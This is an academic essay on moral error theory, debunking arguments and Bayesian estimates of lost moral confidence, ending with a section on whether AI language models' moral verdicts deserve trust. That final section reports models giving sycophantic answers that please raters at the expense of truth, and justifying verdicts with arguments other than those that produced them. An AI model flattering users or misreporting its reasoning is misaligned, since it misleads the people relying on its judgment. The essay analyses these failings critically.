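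Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, agrees that nothing has this authority but denies that moral claims presuppose it. On Finlay's view, to call an act wrong is to say that it frustrates certain ends or violates certain standards. Speakers seldom mention the standard because their listeners usually share it, just as a rugby captain doesn't begin each instruction with "if you want to win". People can agree that Charles Manson's crimes were wrong without supposing that Manson had any reason to care. A speaker can also address someone who plainly rejects her standards as if he shared them, to pressure him to adopt them.

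Finlay also argues that moral claims could be true even if everyone who made them believed in absolute authority. An ancient mariner sees two ships, one at anchor and one adrift, and says that only the second has moved. He may believe in absolute motion, which doesn't exist, but his claim is still true because he applies the word "moved" to things that change position relative to something else. People likewise call acts wrong when the acts violate certain standards, whatever theory of morality they hold.

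This reasoning might seem to support belief in witches as well, since people applied that word to women whose enemies fell ill. Finlay answers that they treated the illness only as evidence of witchcraft. They could imagine a witch whose enemies were all in good health, but not one without supernatural powers. So the dispute depends on whether people can imagine wrongness without authority. Finlay thinks they can, because they can imagine a villain whose crimes are wrong although he has no reason to avoid them. Joyce finds such a thought very odd.

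Finlay has the stronger argument here, at least about the word "wrong". Many people who wonder whether they have any reason to be moral seem to understand the question. The burden of proof is also on the error theorist. As *Error theory* points out, she must show that nothing makes moral claims true, not even facts that depend on people's attitudes or practices.

A partial error theorist should be careful with Finlay's method, though, because it might also vindicate the claims she wants to reject. Perhaps people say that someone deserves punishment whenever he knowingly breaks an important rule, and their belief in a strong kind of free will is only a mistaken theory about what they are saying. Plum's case tests this. He knowingly kills somebody, yet many people withdraw the claim that he deserves blame when they hear about the neuroscientists. This suggests that they treat control as one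 condition of desert. Those who still think he deserves blame may not be making the mistake.

Finlay has some sympathy for an error theory about blameworthiness but regards the wrongness of acts as a separate question. Joyce connects the two, and has argued that an act can't be wrong if people who reject morality could never be to blame for it. Morris (2025), in *Morality*, reports that Joyce's latest book has a chapter against accounts of morality that do without responsibility. Jaquet replies that some moral facts don't require anyone to be responsible. If we discovered that nobody was ever to blame for anything, we would probably still call torture wrong, whereas we couldn't keep calling a shape a triangle after counting four sides.

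### Why a limited error theory is easier to defend

In *A Distinction Without a Difference*, Lillehammer argues that only error theories of limited scope are both plausible and interesting. Suppose someone torn between integrity and loyalty can't decide whether to speak out at a meeting. If a friend with a clearer view of the matter advises her, she would be foolish not to listen. Lillehammer takes it as a fact that people sometimes give and receive good moral advice. A universal error theory conflicts with this fact because it makes every moral claim in the conversation false.

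A defender of the error theory could say that moral advice is good only within the fiction of morality. Lillehammer replies that people made up the rules of Scrabble, but some people really are bad at it, and nobody has to pretend anything to know this. If moral claims are "false" only in a sense that allows for excellent advice, there isn't much wrong with them.

Limited error theories avoid this problem because their proponents criticise some moral claims while relying on others. Dines gives the example of a utilitarian who holds an error theory about moral rights. Dines also suspects that many arguments for a universal error theory really support limited ones.

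Mackie or Joyce would reply that Lillehammer has assumed that some moral claims are true. People also give good advice in the areas that limited error theories attack. For example, an experienced judge might advise a younger one that an offender deserves a lighter sentence. Someone who rejects only desert can still explain why this is good advice, for instance because a longer sentence would cause useless suffering. A universal error theorist rejects all moral claims, so cannot use one to explain it.

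### Prudence

An error theory of all moral claims is still partial if it spares other claims about what people have reason to do. Most error theorists have wanted to keep prudential claims, which concern what is good for a person herself. Their critics raise parity objections, arguing that any argument that all moral claims are false would show the same about prudential claims.

In *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory*, Jaquet (2023) answers by separating two theories that people often confuse. According to the first, moral claims are false because they require *irreducible* facts, which are not identical to any natural facts, such as facts about pain. According to the second, they are false because they require *categorical* reasons, which people have regardless of their desires and which no convention creates. The claim that you should not set a cat on fire entails that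 you have such a reason, but the claim that you should stop smoking apparently doesn't, since your reason to stop depends on your not wanting cancer.

Guy Fletcher objects by imagining two planets. On Earth, people call a life good for someone if it contains the most pleasure. On Twin Earth, they call it good for her if it best satisfies her informed preferences. The two populations seem to disagree about what is good for people, but if each were only naming a natural property, they would be talking about different things. Fletcher infers that prudential facts are irreducible. Jaquet replies that this threatens only the first theory, which rests on doubts about irreducible facts. Someone who objects to categorical reasons can accept irreducible facts about what is good for people, so long as these facts give reasons only to people with suitable desires.

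Brendan Cline complains that error theorists never explain how a desire can give someone a reason. Jaquet thinks they do explain why reasons depend on desires. On their account, a person has reason to do what she would advise herself to do if she were fully informed and reasoned flawlessly, and her advice would depend on what she wants. It would be strange for her to answer "so what?" to such advice, but not to the news that an act would maximise pleasure. If Cline wants a deeper account of how desires produce reasons, error theorists of this kind can admit that they lack one, because the absence of such an account wasn't why they rejected moral reasons.

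Matthew Bedke argues that every reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The fact that taxes pay for schools counts in favour of paying them, and the fact that jogging strengthens bones counts in favour of jogging. If counting in favour is mysterious in the case of taxes, it must also be mysterious in the case of jogging. Similarly, someone who believes only in witches who cast spells on themselves still believes in magic. Jaquet instead compares this to causation. It would be odd for a future event to cause a past one, even though causes, past events and future events are not odd in themselves. In the same way, counting in favour may be objectionable only when it is combined with independence from desire.

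Jaquet's answer works, but it protects a weaker form of prudence than many people would like. He accepts that if you planned to get cancer, you should keep smoking. Anyone who thinks you would still have reason to stop is making a categorical claim, which this theory rejects. The theory also can't help a utilitarian refute her opponents, because a duty to relieve strangers' suffering whatever one wants is categorical too.

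Joyce confines his evolutionary argument to morality, but natural selection also explains people's concern for their own survival, so a similar argument might discredit prudence too. A debunker who wants to keep prudence could answer that facts about what people want make prudential claims true, and that people can learn about their own wants in ordinary ways.

### What to believe

Desires do less to explain reasons for belief. A patient who would rather not know that she is ill still has reason to believe a reliable test. This reason looks categorical, as moral reasons do, and Cuneo (2007) uses the resemblance to defend morality in *The normative web*. He argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what people have reason to believe. Since there are epistemic facts, he concludes that there are moral facts too. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt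 argument because it defends moral facts as no more suspicious than facts that hardly anyone wants to give up.

Error theorists can deny the resemblance, as *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* does. They might say that the patient has reason to believe the test only in the sense that the result is good evidence of illness. This doesn't imply she would be ignoring an authoritative demand if she looked away.

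Cowie, in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, finds a tension between the argument's two main premises. A possible explanation is that almost everyone accepts that there are reasons for belief if these are only a matter of what the evidence supports, but such reasons don't much resemble moral demands. Reasons that have authority over people regardless of what they want would resemble moral demands closely, but an error theorist can doubt that such reasons exist. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) similarly concludes that the argument will do little to persuade people who already reject categorical demands.

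Bart Streumer accepts the resemblance and extends the error theory to all normative claims, including those about prudence and belief. As Dines explains, Streumer argues that if normative properties existed, they would have to be identical to descriptive ones, the sort that ordinary factual language can pick out. He then argues that they can't be identical, because nothing would determine which descriptive property a word like "wrong" stood for. He concludes that there are no normative properties, which implies that nobody has any reason to believe his theory. This doesn't show that the theory is false, and Streumer thinks that nobody can fully believe it. But someone who wants to give others reasons to change their minds about morality can hardly use it.

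### If nothing is wrong, is everything permitted?

Error theories also face a logical puzzle. If no act is wrong, then theft isn't wrong, and since an act that isn't wrong is permitted, theft is permitted. But that sounds like a moral claim, and the theory implies that all such claims are untrue. *Attributing Error Without Taking a Stand* (2017) examines a closely related charge, that error theorists are taking sides within morality when they mean only to describe it.

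Joyce answers, as Finlay reports it, by restricting the theory to simple claims that attribute a moral property to something, and to claims that imply these. "Theft is not wrong" can then be true, as "this canoe is not tapu" is. The error theorist can add that "permitted" has two meanings. If it means only "not forbidden", then theft is permitted, but so is everything else, and this doesn't imply moral approval of any of it. If it means that some moral standard allows theft, then "theft is permitted" doesn't follow from "theft is not wrong", just as a club that doesn't exist gives nobody permission, even though it forbids nothing.

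Other error theorists say that moral claims are neither true nor false because they rest on a false presupposition. On this version, "theft is not wrong" is neither true nor false, just like "theft is wrong", so nobody can infer from it that theft is permitted. Streumer and Wodak (2021) defend a third option in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, arguing that philosophers should revise the standard logic of obligation instead of using it to refute the theory.

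A partial error theorist can welcome some of these inferences. Suppose she denies that criminals deserve to suffer but keeps the principle that it is wrong to hurt people without a good reason. If nobody has another good reason to hurt a particular criminal, it follows that hurting him is wrong. She draws this moral conclusion partly from a moral principle she accepts, not from the error theory alone.

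### Questions for a partial error theory

Five questions decide whether an error theory stays partial. They apply, for example, to Dines's utilitarian who denies that anyone has moral rights.

1. *What do the rejected claims presuppose?* She might say that rights presuppose limits on what may be done to a person that no amount of good to others could override.
2. *Would people keep making the claims without that presupposition?* If they would still speak of rights after deciding that a great enough benefit can override them, she has refuted a theory about rights but not the claim that people have them.
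3. *Do any of her other claims presuppose the same thing?* A duty never to torture one person for the benefit of others presupposes the same kind of limit, so it goes too. The badness of torture doesn't.
4. *Does her reason for denying that the thing exists apply to anything else?* If she rejects absolute limits because they would be irreducible facts, she must ask whether the value of well-being is one as well. If she rejects them because they would require people to let a disaster happen, well-being is safe.
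5. *Do the claims she keeps imply any that she rejects?* If she believes that governments owe each citizen protection from torture, she may already believe that citizens have a right to it.

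## Working out how much confidence to give up

A suspect source may have only partly shaped a moral belief, and people are rarely certain that it shaped the belief at all. Yet most philosophers assume that a debunking argument either removes a belief's justification or leaves it alone. Kahane remarks that if evolution explains only some evaluative beliefs, and people can roughly gauge how much it influenced each one, the result should be "a proportional lowering of justification" rather than scepticism. He doesn't say how to work out the reduction, but the two calculations below show one way. All the numbers in this section are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often moral judgments are right.

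### The chance that a judgment is off track

Suppose a woman has no idea whether some act is wrong. Her confidence that it is wrong is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). She thinks about the act and judges that it is wrong. If a sound process produced her judgment, judgments like it are right 90% of the time. If an off-track process produced it, they are right 50% of the time, no more often than a coin. Let *q* be the chance that the process was off track. Her confidence should be the average of 0.9 and 0.5, weighted by how likely each possibility is:

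(1 − *q*) × 0.9 + *q* × 0.5 = 0.9 − 0.4*q*

Blake learned that subliminal cues might have made her believe in virtual reality therapy. If the chance of priming is one in two, her confidence should fall to 0.70. If the chance is one in three, it should fall to 0.77. If the chance is one in a thousand, her confidence stays at almost 0.90 and she can carry on as before. Because her confidence falls gradually as the chance of priming rises, it matters less exactly how good a reason for doubt has to be before it removes justification.

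She must estimate *q* after taking into account that she made the judgment. For Blake, this could raise *q* from one-half to two-thirds and lower her confidence to 0.63. The correction is larger in Koon's example of the man who may have drunk a drug that makes people hallucinate geese. Suppose there are geese in the field beside his road on one evening in ten, and a drugged driver seems to see geese there every evening. If the chance that the drug affected him was one-half before he looked, it rises to about 0.91 once he seems to see geese. His confidence that there are geese in the field should then be only about 0.18.

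Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* gives a more detailed model that separates two kinds of debunking story. The model starts with someone whose confidence in a moral claim is 0.5. She thinks there is a 90% chance she would find the claim intuitive if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. When she does find it intuitive, her confidence rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.9.

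In a story about contingency, she learns that she could easily have lacked the intuition even if the claim is true, perhaps because people from other cultures lack it. If this lowers the probability of her having the intuition when the claim is true from 90% to 50%, her confidence falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. In a story about inevitability, she learns that she would probably have had the intuition even if the claim were false, as the doting mother would admire her son whatever he did. If this raises the probability of her having the intuition when the claim is false from 10% to 50%, her confidence falls further, to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. Yeo proves that a small increase in the second probability always lowers confidence more than an equal decrease in the first, provided the intuition was some evidence for the claim to begin with. A debunker therefore gains more by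 showing that people would object to pushing a man off a footbridge even if it were permissible than by showing that they might easily not have objected.

In Yeo's model, people lose only the confidence they had gained from the intuition. A utilitarian who never gave any weight to her dislike of pushing has none to lose. Yeo also endorses the philosopher O'Neill's warning against counting one fault twice. If someone already knows how reliable her alarm at close-range violence is, learning that natural selection gave her the alarm shouldn't lower her confidence again.

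### From the targeted beliefs to the kept ones

We can use the same formula to work out how far doubt spreads. Suppose a debunker starts with *q* at 0.2 for both her targeted beliefs and her kept beliefs, so her confidence in each is 0.82. Let *c* be the chance that the two groups share one source. If they do, either both are off track or neither is; otherwise, whether one group is off track is independent of whether the other is.

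She then discovers that the targeted beliefs are off track. If the groups share a source, the kept beliefs are certainly off track too. If they don't, the chance that the kept beliefs are off track is still 0.2. So *q* for the kept beliefs is now *c* + 0.2(1 − *c*), which makes her confidence in them 0.82 − 0.32*c*.

| Chance of a shared source (*c*) | New *q* for the kept beliefs | Confidence in the kept beliefs |
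|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

How far doubt spreads therefore depends on *c*. A debunker who admits that her kept beliefs might share the suspect source loses very little confidence in them when *c* is 0.1, but almost all of it when *c* is 0.9, even if nobody has proved that the source is the same. Critics who say that partial debunking always leads to global debunking are in effect claiming that *c* is close to 1 for every partial argument. That is plausible for the complaint that natural selection doesn't track moral truth, but much less plausible for the complaint about muscular force.

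The model can also help the debunker. If she had investigated the targeted beliefs and found them sound, a shared source would have raised her confidence in the kept ones, to about 0.89 with *c* at 0.9.

The calculation simplifies real cases by allowing only for one shared source or complete independence. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, discusses the idea that independence comes in degrees. Two witnesses who stood next to each other or belong to the same family are partly dependent, even though each saw the event herself. Moral beliefs may be partly dependent too. Natural selection could have shaped both a woman's sympathy for strangers and her alarm at violence, while her education changed only her sympathy. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, suggest that if two reports share few of the reasons why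 either might be wrong, learning that one is unreliable shouldn't much change anyone's trust in the other. A debunker should therefore ask which faults the two groups of beliefs share, as well as whether they have a common source.

The calculation also compares an off-track process to a coin. Claveau and Grenier find this comparison strange for a single unreliable source that gives several reports, because such a source is more likely to err in the same direction each time. If a bias towards one's own group produced ten moral judgments, the judgments would probably agree with one another, but their agreement would not be evidence that they were true.

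Finally, the calculation treats a moral judgment like an instrument reading. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains why this works for eyesight but runs into trouble when people doubt their own reasoning. A cargo pilot thinks there is an even chance that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles, then studies her gauges and becomes confident that she does. Ground control then tells her that she has been short of oxygen, which leaves pilots feeling normal but no better than chance at interpreting such evidence. It seems that her confidence should go back to 0.5. But if somebody had asked her before take-off how likely a plane with those readings was to have enough fuel, she would have given a high figure, and she wouldn't have thought that the state of her brain made any difference to it. If she followed that earlier estimate, she would ignore the warning.

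The calculation therefore suits intuitions, which resemble readings, better than conclusions people reach by argument. Schoenfield (2022) is more pessimistic in *Deferring to Doubt*, where she suggests that nobody can justify a principle that requires people to give up beliefs in such cases without also recommending scepticism about everything. If Schoenfield is right, debunkers who set *q* at 0.2 for the beliefs they keep are relying on a trust in their own judgment that they can't fully defend.

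### Where the lost confidence goes

If someone's confidence that an act is wrong falls from 0.9 to 0.5, her confidence that it isn't wrong rises from 0.1 to 0.5. This only leaves her undecided, though it can look like evidence that the act is permissible. Kahane says that debunking the belief that *p* can at most raise the *relative* justification of not-*p*.

Someone who learns that a judgment is off-track returns to the confidence she had before she made it, which need not be 0.5. Suppose a woman has theoretical reasons to think it permissible to push the man off the footbridge, so her confidence that pushing is wrong starts at 0.2. Her intuition that it is wrong, if she thinks it 90% reliable, raises this to about 0.69. If she then learns that the intuition is worthless, she returns to 0.2 and thinks that pushing is probably permissible. Her theoretical reasons support that conclusion,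 and the debunking argument only removes the intuition that counted against it. She can't simply assume those reasons in a debate with a deontologist. On Yeo's account, both sides must accept a starting point without argument, and a deontologist wouldn't accept 0.2.

A debunking story counts directly in favour of not-*p* only if people would be more likely to find *p* intuitive if it were false than if it were true. Yeo gives an example in which someone has a 30% chance of having the intuition if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false, so having it lowers her confidence from 0.5 to about 0.27. But Yeo knows of no real intuition like this and offers only an imaginary case, in which a demon who is an expert on morality wants people to get it wrong.

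Not-*p* may also cover several possibilities. Someone who becomes less confident that pain is bad could become more confident that it is neutral or that it is good. Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, argue that nearly all the lost confidence should go to the view that pain is neutral. One might object that evolution also explains why people believe pain isn't good, so that belief needs debunking too. Mogensen and MacAskill reply that everyone is confident that having an odd number of hairs on one's left shin is neither good nor bad in itself, though natural selection didn't favour that particular belief. People hold it because it is simpler not to suppose that something has value when there is no reason to think so. If someone loses her reason to think pain is bad, the same preference for simplicity should lead her to think it neutral.

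This seems right as long as debunking doesn't undermine the preference for simplicity. Someone who thinks that people overvalue simplicity in ethics, as Tersman suggests, would have less reason to agree. Even then, she would need some positive reason to think that pain is good.

### Rebuilding from the less suspect intuitions

*Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer 2008) offers a way to decide which moral beliefs to rely on after losing confidence in many of them. Intuitionists like Huemer think there are objective moral truths and people's knowledge of them rests ultimately on intuition. Most intuitionists have defended something close to common-sense morality, but Huemer thinks they should be ready to reject a good deal of it, because some intuitions are much more open to charges of bias than others.

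Street argues that if evolution contaminated people's values from the start, reflection only compares some contaminated judgments with others. Huemer replies with an example in which a detective separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two give the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four give four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, yet the detective can be confident of the number that two of them gave, because if the witnesses were guessing at random, the chance that two would give the same wrong number would be about one in 145 million. Huemer thinks true moral intuitions would likewise tend to fit together even if they were a minority, while false ones would conflict with them and with each other.

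The detective's reasoning depends on the witnesses not having talked to each other. If two intuitions independently support a claim and each alone would justify a confidence of 0.82, together they justify about 0.95. If the second merely repeats the first, the figure stays at 0.82. The intuitions Huemer himself finds suspicious include the ideas that people owe more to their own children, that loyalty to one's own society is a virtue, and that human beings matter far more than other animals. These fit together rather well, as one would expect if they came from a shared bias, so coherence alone can't identify the true intuitions.

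Huemer's screening rules help with this. He recommends relying on a large body of intuitions that fit together rather than on any single one, and setting aside those that few people share or that flatter one's own culture. He also distrusts intuitions that favour oneself or behaviour likely to spread one's genes. In the calculation, this amounts to giving each intuition its own *q* instead of using one figure for all of them.

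How much confidence to give up also depends on how general the intuition is. People have strong feelings about particular cases, and evolution and culture are more likely to have shaped their reactions to these than to abstract principles. But people tend to judge abstract principles by thinking of typical examples, so they can miss exceptions. For example, the principle that an effect wouldn't have happened without its cause seems obvious until one imagines two assassins who shoot at the same man. The bullet that arrives first kills him, but the other would have killed him anyway. Moderately general rules, such as "adultery is wrong", have both weaknesses.

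Huemer puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how moral judgments can fit together but don't imply that any particular thing is good or bad. One is that when one thing is better than a second, it is also better than anything the second is better than. Another is that if two acts are each wrong, it is wrong to do both. It is hard to see how emotion, culture or natural selection would have biased people towards these intuitions.

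He uses the second principle against deontology. Suppose one act would harm Ann by one unit and benefit Ben by two, and another would harm Ben by one and benefit Ann by two. Many deontologists think it can be wrong to harm one person to give another a slightly greater benefit, so they may have to say that each act is wrong. Yet someone who does both leaves Ann and Ben each one unit better off, which hardly seems wrong. Huemer admits that deontologists have possible replies. For instance, they can say that the second act isn't wrong if one also performs the first. This reply looks promising because it fits Huemer's more careful version of the principle: if it is wrong to do A, and wrong to do B *given that one does A*, then it is wrong to do both.

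Formal intuitions also can't replace the beliefs that debunking threatens most. They can be used to show that some moral views are inconsistent, but none of them implies that pain or death is bad. To get further, Huemer needs some intuitions with content, and he has to argue that these are less suspect than the ones he rejects. He thinks the case for revision is clearest in sexual morality, where people's feelings are strong, cultures differ, and evolution explains many shared attitudes. He leaves open how far revision should go elsewhere. In an online summary of the article, also called *Revisionary Intuitionism*, he explains how a utilitarian could use his method and says that on some days he finds the utilitarian case appealing, until he remembers examples such as the doctor who harvests a patient's organs.

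### Deciding what to do when beliefs about well-being are in doubt

Utilitarians who debunk their opponents' intuitions may have to accept a similar argument against their own belief that pain is bad. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that utilitarianism would still be able to guide people's choices, because a debunking argument should never reduce anyone's confidence in a moral view to zero. People should leave room for future evidence in the view's favour, and they can't be certain that the debunking argument is sound.

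They assume that when someone is unsure which moral theory is true, she should consider how strongly each theory favours each option and give more weight to the theories she finds more likely. In their example, an evil mastermind offers a woman the chance to electrocute one person. If she refuses, he will electrocute two others. Utilitarianism gives electrocuting the one person 25 points and refusing 5, while deontology gives electrocuting 5 and refusing 25. If pain is neither good nor bad, both theories give each option 15, since neither option harms anyone. She multiplies each score by her confidence in that combination of moral theory and view about pain, then adds up the results for each option.

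| Her confidence | Electrocute one | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology 70%, utilitarianism 30%; pain is bad 99% | 11.04 | 18.96 |
| Deontology 30%, utilitarianism 70%; pain is bad 99% | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| Deontology 30%, utilitarianism 70%; pain is bad 30% | 16.2 | 13.8 |

Debunking deontology reverses her decision, but debunking the badness of pain doesn't change it back. If pain is neutral, her choice makes no difference, so she can ignore that possibility when she compares the options. The gap between the totals shrinks as she becomes less sure that pain is bad, but the same option has the higher total until her confidence reaches zero.

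The result depends on rejecting the rival rule that people should act on the theory they find most likely. In the last row of the table, the most likely combination is utilitarianism together with the view that pain is neutral, at 49%, so someone who followed the rival rule would have no reason to prefer either option. Mogensen and MacAskill reject this rule because its advice depends on arbitrary choices about how to divide up theories. Their objection is fair here, because utilitarianism would have 70% if she counted it as a single theory, with or without the view that pain is neutral.

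A more serious limit is that some theories still favour one option when pain is neutral. A deontologist may think that electrocuting someone without his consent violates his rights even if it doesn't harm him. Suppose that, if pain is neutral, deontology gives refusing 20 points and electrocuting 10. With confidence in the badness of pain at 30%, electrocuting still scores slightly higher, at 15.15 to 14.85. At 10%, refusing scores higher, at 15.95 to 14.05. The ranking reverses at about 27%. Debunking the badness of pain can therefore cancel the effect of debunking deontology, although Mogensen and MacAskill point out that many disputes between the two theories concern only how to weigh harms and benefits.

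The same problem arises when a choice affects something other than pain. If a utilitarian could spend money on pain relief or on a museum, she would have to compare her confidence that pain is bad with her confidence that beauty is good in itself. Mogensen and MacAskill think that evolution also explains why people value beauty and knowledge, so these values wouldn't automatically take priority over relieving pain, but she can no longer ignore the doubt about pain.

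Kahane worries that only strange views of well-being would survive debunking, such as the view that a good life consists of celibate communion with God. Mogensen and MacAskill answer that they found these views extremely unlikely before considering any debunking argument, and that such arguments give them no reason to find them much more likely. Confidence that pain is good would also cancel out an equal amount of confidence that pain is bad. Someone with 38% confidence in ordinary utilitarianism and 2% in a version that promotes pain should act as if she had 36% in the ordinary version and 4% in a view that treats all options as equal.

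Finally, a debunking argument might also undermine the utilitarian principle, if that principle is only an extension of evolved concern for relatives and neighbours. Mogensen and MacAskill reply that rival theories are closer to those evolved concerns and should therefore lose more confidence. For example, someone's confidence in deontology might fall from 60% to 20% and her confidence in utilitarianism from 40% to 20%, with the rest going to the view that nothing matters. That view doesn't favour any option, so utilitarianism now influences her decisions as much as deontology does, where before it had less influence. This reply is reasonable if evolution is the only suspect source. If people also accept utilitarianism because they overvalue simple theories, it might lose at least as much confidence as its rivals.

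## Weighing an AI system's moral judgment when its human sources are suspect

Someone who has lost confidence in a moral judgment may want a second opinion, and many people now ask an AI system for one. Joshua May, who helped develop the debunker's dilemma, told UAB Reporter (2026) that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, and even to the ethics column in the *New York Times*. They might have preferred it for its tone. Before someone lets an AI system's answer change their mind about pushing the stranger off the footbridge, they need to know what produced the answer and whether that source responds to the moral truth.

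### How a language model comes by its verdicts

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of human writing, without having to teach it morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies which found that models' internal states distinguish right from wrong in ways that resemble people's judgments, apparently just from learning how people write.

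Developers then adjust the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare its answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Some developers get part of this feedback from other AI systems. Developers may also write principles for the model to follow, as Anthropic does for Claude. *Governing AI through character*, which examines Anthropic's public texts, observes that the company's judgments often enter at this early stage, through its choice of principles, labels and thresholds.

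A model's verdict therefore has a causal history, which a debunker can examine like that of any human intuition. She need not decide whether the model believes anything. The belief at issue belongs to the woman who accepts the answer, and the process behind it runs from other people's moral reactions, through the model's training, to her. Part of this process is also easier to study than natural selection. Developers can repeat the training with one thing changed, but nobody can rerun human prehistory. (Outsiders can check much less, because companies usually keep their training data secret.)

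### The inheritance argument

Suppose people object to pushing the stranger mainly because muscular force alarms them, and a model objects because it learned from what those people wrote. According to the inheritance argument, the model's objection is then no better supported than theirs. Similarly, a neighbour who praises the doting mother's son only because she has heard his mother praise him gives nobody a further reason to admire him.

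In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish predicting people's moral verdicts from reasoning about morality. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics problems would reproduce their mistakes.

Learning from millions of writers may cancel out errors that differ from person to person, such as those that depend on which of two cases somebody happened to read first. It won't cancel out errors that most people share, and personal force made people more disapproving in all three groups of countries that Bago and colleagues studied. Training mostly on English text can also skew a model towards the values of rich Western societies, as *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* notes.

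A better reply is that human writing contains arguments, objections to those arguments, and reports of Greene's experiments, as well as intuitions. A model might condemn the push because of what philosophers have written about using people as means. But someone who relies on this possibility needs evidence that the arguments produce the verdict, rather than the far more common gut reactions.

The inheritance argument also casts only as much doubt on a model's moral judgments as people's own intuitions deserve. If the human judgment that five deaths are worse than one survives debunking, so does a model's version of it. Only a global debunker, who doubts all human moral judgments, can use the argument against all of a model's moral judgments.

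### Superfluity, exclusion and the facsimile problem

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using a model's causal history against it. The paper is about whether language models have minds, so the distinction needs some adjustment before it applies to moral evidence.

According to a *superfluity* argument, we don't need some mental capacity to explain what a model does. For example, a model's training text is full of reports of conscious experience, so we can explain the model's own reports without supposing that it experiences anything. According to an *exclusion* argument, the model's history rules the capacity out. Emily Bender and colleagues argued that models can't understand language because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

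The inheritance argument resembles a superfluity argument. It holds that human writing explains why the model condemns the push, so there is no need to suppose that the model has detected any wrongness. Grzankowski and colleagues say that the debunking explanation in such an argument must compete with the explanation it is meant to replace, and must be the better of the two.

They think most such arguments fail the first test. To predict what follows "2 + 2 =", a model has to do something like arithmetic, so being trained only to predict text doesn't show that it can't add. In the same way, a model might learn to reason about right and wrong by learning to predict moral arguments. This is a good answer to the claim that models can't reason, but it doesn't answer the inheritance argument. A model that had learned to reason about morality exactly as people do would still share whatever is wrong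 with people's moral reasoning, and ethics has no equivalent of checking a sum by counting.

The second test is more useful to a debunker. "It was trained to predict text" explains a moral verdict poorly because it fits any output the model could give. "It learned from people who react to muscular force" is a better explanation because it predicts that the model will condemn pushing a man with a pole more severely than dropping him through a trapdoor.

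An exclusion argument about moral judgment would be that nobody can recognise moral reasons without feelings, a body or concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that accounts of human moral judgment usually include emotional evaluation and embodied experience, and that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation and concern for others. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to such arguments that anyone making them must show both that the condition is necessary and that models fail to meet it. They add that both claims are usually contested.

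A simpler reply is that a model's lack of feeling would make its verdicts worse evidence only if it made them less accurate. Smith's thermometer doesn't understand heat, but its reading is still evidence of how warm his office is. Greene thinks that alarm leads people to mistaken judgments, so he has little reason to object that a model doesn't feel any.

How a model arrives at its verdicts still matters because it affects how well they will hold up in unfamiliar cases. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) describe a *facsimile problem*, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. May, a co-author, distinguishes moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). If a model condemns lies because of how people usually describe them, its answers will be right only when lies are described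 in the usual way.

May did not think in April 2026 that any current system had moral competence, although he thought future ones might. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes today's systems as probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because a model could write better moral arguments than most people while something other than those arguments determined its verdicts.

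A model's explanation of its moral verdicts doesn't settle what determined them. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas. For eight of the models, they could compare the reasoning before each verdict with the justification after it, and in every one of these models the type of argument changed on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. For instance, a model might weigh consequences beforehand and cite a rule afterwards. A verdict can have two good reasons behind it, so the change doesn't prove rationalisation, but a debunker shouldn't assume that the reason a model gives is the basis of its answer.

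### The new-source argument

Training also gives a model's verdicts causes that human intuitions lack. According to the new-source argument, training rewards approval or compliance rather than moral truth, so it is an off-track process even if the human intuitions behind it are sound.

Human feedback is the clearest example. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how models rewarded for matching users' beliefs began to give answers that pleased their raters at the expense of the truth, a tendency called sycophancy. If a model tells a woman that pushing the stranger is wrong because she has hinted that she thinks so, it would have given her the same answer whether or not pushing him was wrong.

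Rewarding good arguments instead of agreeable verdicts may not solve the problem. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a model to argue about dilemmas from assigned ethical standpoints and to judge the competing arguments itself. The paper acknowledges that this could favour arguments that merely sound good. According to its subtitle, the training makes models "decisive but pliable". A decisive answer is weak evidence of insight if it gives way easily under pressure.

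Written principles create a similar difficulty. If a developer trains a model to call some practice wrong, the model will do so whether or not the practice is wrong.

One reply is that every source of testimony has been through something like this. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), discussing what AI systems report about their inner states, remarks that "No training regime leaves testimony untainted". The same applies to moral upbringing. Parents reward children for moral opinions they approve of, and Kumar and May's example of the angry parent shows that a child can learn something about right and wrong this way.

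How well human approval trains a model's moral judgment depends on why people approve. If the raters preferred an answer because they judged it morally correct, the training passed on their intuitions, which the inheritance argument already covers. The new-source argument adds something only where they preferred an answer for other reasons, such as fluency or flattery. The reasons behind written principles matter in the same way. A company's staff may have thought hard about lying and reached a justified view, which their rule then passes on. But they may instead have chosen the rule to avoid lawsuits, in which case the model's verdict is little evidence about whether lying is wrong.

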